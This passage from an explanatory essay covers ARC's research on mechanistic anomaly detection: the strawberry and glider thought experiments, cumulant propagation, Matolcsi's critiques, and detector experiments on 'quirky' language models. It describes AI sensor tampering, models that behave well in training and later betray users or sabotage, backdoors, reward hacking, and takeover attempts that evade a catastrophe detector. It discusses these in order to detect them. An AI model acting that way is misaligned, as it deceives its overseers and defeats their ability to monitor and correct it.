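| Atom-for-atom replica | Not a strawberry | A copying machine, not ancestry, brought the right properties together |
| Berry from a plant with a synthesised copy of a strawberry's genome | Not a strawberry | Sequencing and synthesis brought the right genes together |
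| Berry that a robot picked in a field | Strawberry | Its properties arose and persisted in the usual way |
| Berry that was smashed in transit and carefully rebuilt | Not a strawberry | Reconstruction restored its properties |

Some of these verdicts are conditional. The laboratory imitation fails only if the observations are strict enough to exclude nearly all fakes from the training set. The usual explanation of how a strawberry gets in front of a camera involves human pickers, so if robots have never picked strawberries before, the robot's berry needs the same remedy as the glider gun. Christiano thought the verdict on the rebuilt berry should ideally depend on whether people would still have called the smashed one a strawberry.

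The replica and the berry from the synthesised genome are like the gun's glider in that each is the right kind of thing with an unusual origin, but the strawberry case needs a further explanation. One glider sets off both sensors, so the glider is enough to explain why they correlate. A strawberry's colour and flavour come from different substances in the fruit, so we also have to explain why those substances occur together. In ordinary strawberries, the explanation is their genes and, further back, a shared evolutionary history, which a replica does not have.

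### Is a perfect copy good enough?

Christiano at first thought rejecting the replica was a bug, but he became convinced it was right. He compared the case with asking an AI to move him from one place to another. The AI should not kill him and instantly put a perfect copy at the destination, even if it has worked out that his atoms are always changing anyway. He now wanted "strawberry" to refer to whatever in the AI's model gives rise to the correlation among strawberry observations, rather than to a configuration of atoms that behaves like a strawberry.

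A reader objected in the comments that such a replacement would be acceptable, because a person *is* their information system. On this view, a concept such as "this person" refers to a pattern, and anything with that pattern qualifies, however it came about, so rejecting the copy would be a false alarm. On Christiano's view, the concept refers to something with a particular causal history, so accepting the copy would mean failing to detect a death.

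The example of the person supports caution more than it supports Christiano's account of what concepts refer to. An AI that wrongly refuses to make a copy forces the traveller to find another way to travel, while one that wrongly makes a copy leaves the traveller dead. A strawberry's history matters little to somebody who only wants to eat it, and a shopper might well accept the berry from the synthesised genome. Christiano also noted that a copying machine could reproduce some parts of a strawberry and leave out others, which is a good reason to distrust copying machines but doesn't apply to a replica that is stipulated to be perfect.

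Christiano's account also makes the meaning of "strawberry" depend on the training set. If copying machines had made a large share of the strawberries in it, no explanation could reach 99.9999% without including those machines, and replicas would count as strawberries. People who share the reader's view could add replicas to the training set. They would first need examples they knew were perfect copies, which may be as hard to get as trustworthy examples of glider guns.

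## Does the method carry over to real AI systems?

Christiano could write the glider argument himself because he had stipulated that the scientists' model runs the Game of Life. Nobody can do this for a large neural network, so ARC's plan needs three things that the toy problem supplies for free:

- a definition of "explanation" exact enough for a program to check
- a way to find an explanation of a model that nobody understands
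- a rule for deciding whether an explanation captures a particular case

ARC's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* again uses gliders as an example and rates all three as very difficult. ARC expected significant progress on the definition and the rule within six months. It had no simple argument that finding explanations would be tractable, and considered this the main technical risk.

### Cumulant propagation

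ARC's working example of a heuristic argument was cumulant propagation, from the paper by Christiano, Neyman and Xu on the presumption of independence. Cumulants are a series of statistics that begins with the mean and the variance. Joint cumulants, the simplest of which is the covariance, describe how quantities vary together. Higher ones describe features of the joint distribution that means and covariances don't capture.

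ARC starts from the known distribution of a neural network's inputs and works out the cumulants layer by layer, using each layer's cumulants to calculate the next, until it reaches the output. There are too many cumulants to track, so the calculation leaves some out. Treating a joint cumulant as zero is a way of presuming independence, because independent quantities have joint cumulants of zero.

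A small example shows what each statistic adds. Let a, b and c be independent coin flips, each worth +1 or −1, and let a program compute

u = a + b, v = b + c, and then w = u × v

All the means start at zero, so an estimate that tracks only means gives w a mean of 0 × 0 = 0. The true mean is 1. Tracking covariances corrects this, because u and v share the input b:

E[w] = E[u]E[v] + Cov(u, v) = 0 + Var(b) = 1

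Means and covariances alone give an estimate of 2 × 2 + 1² = 5 for the variance of w, but the true value is 3. The estimate omits a fourth-order joint cumulant, which is −2.

In this example, b corresponds to the glider. The step from Var(b) to Cov(u, v) has the same form as the link from Var(glider) to Cov(A, B) in the latest-common-cause test. We can remove that term from the calculation and see how much of the result is lost, as the search over sub-explanations requires. This is why ARC hoped the scheme would also supply a rule for capture.

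The number of cumulants rises quickly with their order. A layer of 1,000 neurons has 1,000 means, 500,500 variances and covariances, and about 167 million third-order cumulants. In late 2022 ARC was working on a special case in which covariances are enough to predict how much a model's output varies on the training set. ARC was trying to detect backdoors, which are hidden triggers that somebody has trained into a model to change its behaviour.

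### Finding an explanation

One might hope that an explanation is always smaller than the model it explains. If so, a training process that can find a model with 175 billion parameters could perhaps also find an explanation of the same size. No human could read the result, but ARC's method doesn't require anyone to.

Gliders show that this hope is too simple. ARC estimates that about 200 bits are enough to express the rules of Life, while the explanation of some correlation might depend on a particular pattern of 250 cells. But a pattern that appears at random can only cause a large correlation if the model's random grids contain it fairly often, so a search that tries as many random cells as the model simulates should also find it. ARC's revised conjecture was that finding an explanation takes no more computation than finding and running the model. ARC had neither a strong argument for the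 general case nor a clear counterexample.

A trained network could be harder to search than a random grid. Most cryptographers believe one can scramble a program so thoroughly that its code reveals nothing useful beyond its inputs and outputs. If a network's weights were scrambled this way, studying the finished network would be hopeless. ARC therefore plans to watch the training process and record each piece of structure as it forms.

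Even with a good explanation of the model, telling two mechanisms apart might take too much computation. Christiano's example comes from number theory. If n is prime, then xⁿ and x leave the same remainder when divided by n, for every whole number x. A few composite numbers, such as 561 = 3 × 11 × 17, also have this property, but for a different reason. Mathematicians know efficient tests that separate these numbers from primes. Christiano wanted to know whether an efficient test must exist whenever two mechanisms are clearly distinct.

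ARC's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* gives some reasons to think that the answer is no in theory, and discusses four ways to deal with sensor tampering anyway. If no efficient reporter could tell tampering from safety, even perfect labels for every situation would not be enough to train an honest one, and "eliciting latent knowledge" would be the wrong name for the problem.

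In *Returning to ARC* (2026), Christiano thought it very likely that good explanations of neural networks exist, but less than 50% likely that finding them is tractable. His optimism comes from the history of mathematics, where people have usually managed to explain the surprising patterns they found. But people found those patterns by hand, so this history is weaker evidence about the far more complex patterns found by training.

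### A defence that looks like an attack

David Matolcsi worked on ARC's theory from October 2023 to January 2025. He left sceptical of the agenda and published his objections in May 2025, with ARC's support. One objection concerns the foiled theft, which the latest-common-cause test was supposed to allow. In his scenario, no training example involves nanobots, but a robber sends a swarm of them to steal the diamond. The AI builds its own swarm, which shoots down the robber's before it leaves the vault. Matolcsi found it hard to believe that any method would count this as the usual reason for a diamond on camera and still count tampering as unusual.

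Matolcsi's colleagues accepted that something as outlandish as the nanobots would probably cause a false alarm if the method relied only on a set of examples. Matolcsi expected false alarms even when the robber brought a slightly different drill. He was not sure the disagreement mattered much, since nobody had an algorithm whose false alarms they could count.

ARC's later proposal relies on the fact that half-finished tampering leaves the sensors inconsistent. If an AI fakes the pictures from two cameras and we delete half of its actions, one camera may show the diamond and the other an empty vault. If the AI actually defends the diamond and we delete half of its actions, the robber may succeed, but then both cameras will show an empty vault. So we could use the predictor to work out what the cameras would show after each possible deletion, and reject the plan if any deletion makes the pictures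 inconsistent.

Matolcsi considered this clever and possibly useful, but had several doubts:

- The AI might hire people to tamper with the cameras. Deleting part of that plan probably leaves either a complete job or none, so the pictures agree. One could delete parts of the explanation instead of parts of the plan, but he did not know what picture would result from deleting a fact such as "gravity is constant".
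- The robber might tamper too. If an honest AI protects both cameras and we delete half of its work, the robber fakes one picture and not the other, and the honest plan fails the test. ARC acknowledged this weakness and had no solution.
- Trying every subset of actions takes exponential time. This worried him less, because a cleverer search might be enough.

He also saw little connection between this proposal and heuristic arguments.

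ARC often worked on a simpler problem where the definition of an anomaly is not in dispute. A slow, trusted model and a fast, untrusted one solve the same tasks, and an anomaly is any case where their answers differ. The detector has to detect this in the time the fast model takes. Matolcsi was pessimistic about this problem too. The slow model might play chess by searching every line of play to the end, while the fast one is a neural network that often chooses the same moves. He could not imagine a way to match the network's activations to parts of that exhaustive search.

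An ARC researcher who replied to him considered false alarms one of his most serious objections. The researcher didn't think the case for ARC's work depended on anomaly detection, and expected a formal theory of heuristic arguments that works on neural networks to be useful for something. This defends the research programme but doesn't address the point about nanobots.

### A betrayal with the usual reason

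Matolcsi had a separate objection about models that behave well in training and betray their users later. Such a model does both because they help it gain power in the long run, so one could say that both happen for the same reason. A narrower definition of "the same reason" might exclude the betrayal, but would also produce more false alarms. Researchers outside ARC had noticed the same problem and suggested that a good enough explanation would have to mention whether the model believes it can succeed, which changes at the moment of betrayal.

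A reader raised a similar objection under ARC's 2022 post. They suggested that the model's deceptive reasoning might already affect its outputs in training, for example because it has read the post, and the explanation of its training behaviour would then include deception. Christiano thought the method could handle this. He pointed out in the same discussion that ARC's rule flags a new case if even one acceptable explanation fails to capture it.

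ARC's post suggests what that explanation could be. The method explains why outputs vary, and in training they vary because the model's beliefs about the world vary, while its decision to answer honestly stays fixed. In a betrayal, the outputs depend on a strategy for deceiving people. This is a fair answer to the broad form of Matolcsi's objection, since a motive that never changes explains none of the variation in training. The answer is weaker if the model already committed small, unnoticed acts of sabotage in training, as Matolcsi thought possible. The decision then varies, and the detector can leave sabotage out of the explanation only if sabotage accounts for no more than ε of the training effect.

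Matolcsi also worried about which facts an explanation may take as given. Any explanation must include some facts without a reason, such as that "Obama" often follows "Barack". If "the model behaves well when asked" could be one of them, the explanation could miss deception. Christiano answered in 2026 that ARC now wants to explain everything the network computes and take only facts about the data as given, preferably simple ones. The fact that a particular model always behaves well is about as complicated as the model itself, so he expected no sensible learning method to assume it. He acknowledged that this makes the agenda look much more ambitious and moves the difficulty to its earlier steps.

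### Experiments

ARC's November 2022 post proposed an experiment based on its version of the glider problem, in which an agent sends in gliders from the edge of the grid. A network would be given the starting grid and the agent's gliders, and would learn to predict each sensor's reading at every step. Unlike the model in the December version, this network would have to learn the rules of Life. ARC thought the sensor readings alone would probably not teach it enough, and suggested also training it to predict the state of the whole grid. The experimenters would have to treat that extra output as unreadable, because otherwise they could simply define a glider in terms of cells.

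The post also suggested tests on language models. For instance, a character in a story may answer a factual question wrongly because the model lacks the answer, or because the model predicts that the character doesn't know it. A detector given only examples of the first kind should flag examples of the second.

EleutherAI, a research group that works on open language models, ran a related experiment in 2023. It trained models to answer correctly when a prompt began with "Alice" and to follow a fixed but unreliable rule when it began with "Bob". A detector given only easy Alice questions then had to pick out the Bob cases among hard questions. Its average AUROC was 0.95. AUROC is the probability that the detector rates a random Bob case as more anomalous than a random Alice case, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. But a detector could do well just by detecting which name is in the prompt.

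In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) made this harder by using 16 names for each character. The trusted examples used four of the Alice-like names and the easiest quarter of the questions. The test used twelve other names of each kind and the hardest quarter. They tried many detectors on two small open models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B.

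One of the simplest detectors records a layer's activations on the trusted examples and computes their mean μ and covariance matrix Σ. A new case with activations z then gets the score

√((z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ))

This is the distance from the trusted average, adjusted for how much the activations normally vary in each direction.

The best detectors that saw only trusted examples averaged about 0.85 on Mistral and 0.76 on Llama. The best detectors that also saw the unlabelled test cases averaged 0.94 and 0.79. Scores differed greatly between tasks. The table gives the average over detectors for five of the ten tasks, with the best score in brackets.

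| Task | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.86 (1.00) | 0.93 (1.00) |
| Subtraction | 0.92 (1.00) | 0.90 (1.00) |
| Squaring | 0.96 (0.98) | 0.97 (1.00) |
| City populations | 0.91 (0.99) | 0.49 (0.58) |
| Sentiment of a text | 0.49 (0.76) | 0.53 (0.74) |

On city populations, detection was nearly perfect with one model but close to guesswork with Llama, even though Llama had learned to answer differently for Bob. No detector worked across all models and tasks. Johnston and colleagues concluded that such methods may be useful when little is at stake, but that high-stakes uses probably need better detectors and better tests.

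Questions on which Alice and Bob give the same answer are the closest to the glider problem, because only the mechanism differs. The best detector for Mistral still scored 0.93 on these questions. This is encouraging, but the detector may have been responding only to the kind of character named in the prompt, and not to how the model reached its answer.

Activation-based detectors share this limitation. They measure how unusual a network's internal state is, but not whether the unusual part affected the output. In the Game of Life, such a detector might flag a dense clump of cells far from the glider's path, which a detector based on explanations should ignore. Johnston and colleagues also tried detectors that estimate how much individual components of the network influence the answer, which is closer to identifying the reason for it. These did worse overall, but sometimes did modestly better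 than chance where activation-based detectors failed. None of the detectors used a heuristic argument, so the scores are not evidence for or against ARC's own method.

### What ARC works on instead

ARC's more recent overview lists mechanistic anomaly detection as an optional part of the agenda, mostly set aside for now. The researcher who wrote the overview could not say how it would work and doubted that anyone else at ARC could, though many colleagues remained optimistic. The overview also says that a working version would solve both deceptive alignment and reward hacking, where a model gets a high score without doing what the score was meant to measure.

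ARC now concentrates on estimating how often a model will do something catastrophic. Suppose a second program, a catastrophe detector, scores each of the model's outputs. ARC's *Competing with sampling* points out that estimating the average score by running the model on random inputs is extremely slow when catastrophes are rare. A failure with probability one in a billion would take about a billion runs, on average, to appear. Rare failures may also become common when circumstances change. Hilton (2025), in *Low probability estimation*, gave the example of a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032.

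ARC therefore wants to calculate the estimate from the model's weights. Its *matching sampling principle* conjectures that, for any type of network and any desired precision, some calculation of this kind does at least as well as sampling, on average over random networks of that type. The calculation must never assume that unexamined behaviour resembles examined behaviour. For one simple type of network, ARC has a version of cumulant propagation that is more efficient than sampling.

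Trained networks are harder because training gives them structure that random networks lack, and the calculation has to account for it. Christiano acknowledged in a comment on *Returning to ARC* that ARC could not yet explain even the simplest trained networks. He said it would be a huge milestone to explain AlgZoo, a collection of tiny networks that includes one with 432 parameters.

Sensor tampering would remain a problem even if these estimates worked, because a model smarter than the catastrophe detector could find ways to fool it. Christiano suggested estimating the chance that something would look horribly wrong if people investigated. He expected this to warn of most takeover attempts, but not of one that the investigators would miss. ARC would again need a way to refer to the causes of what people observe to catch such an attempt. ARC has spent little time on this recently, because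 Christiano expects the main bottleneck to be finding explanations at all.
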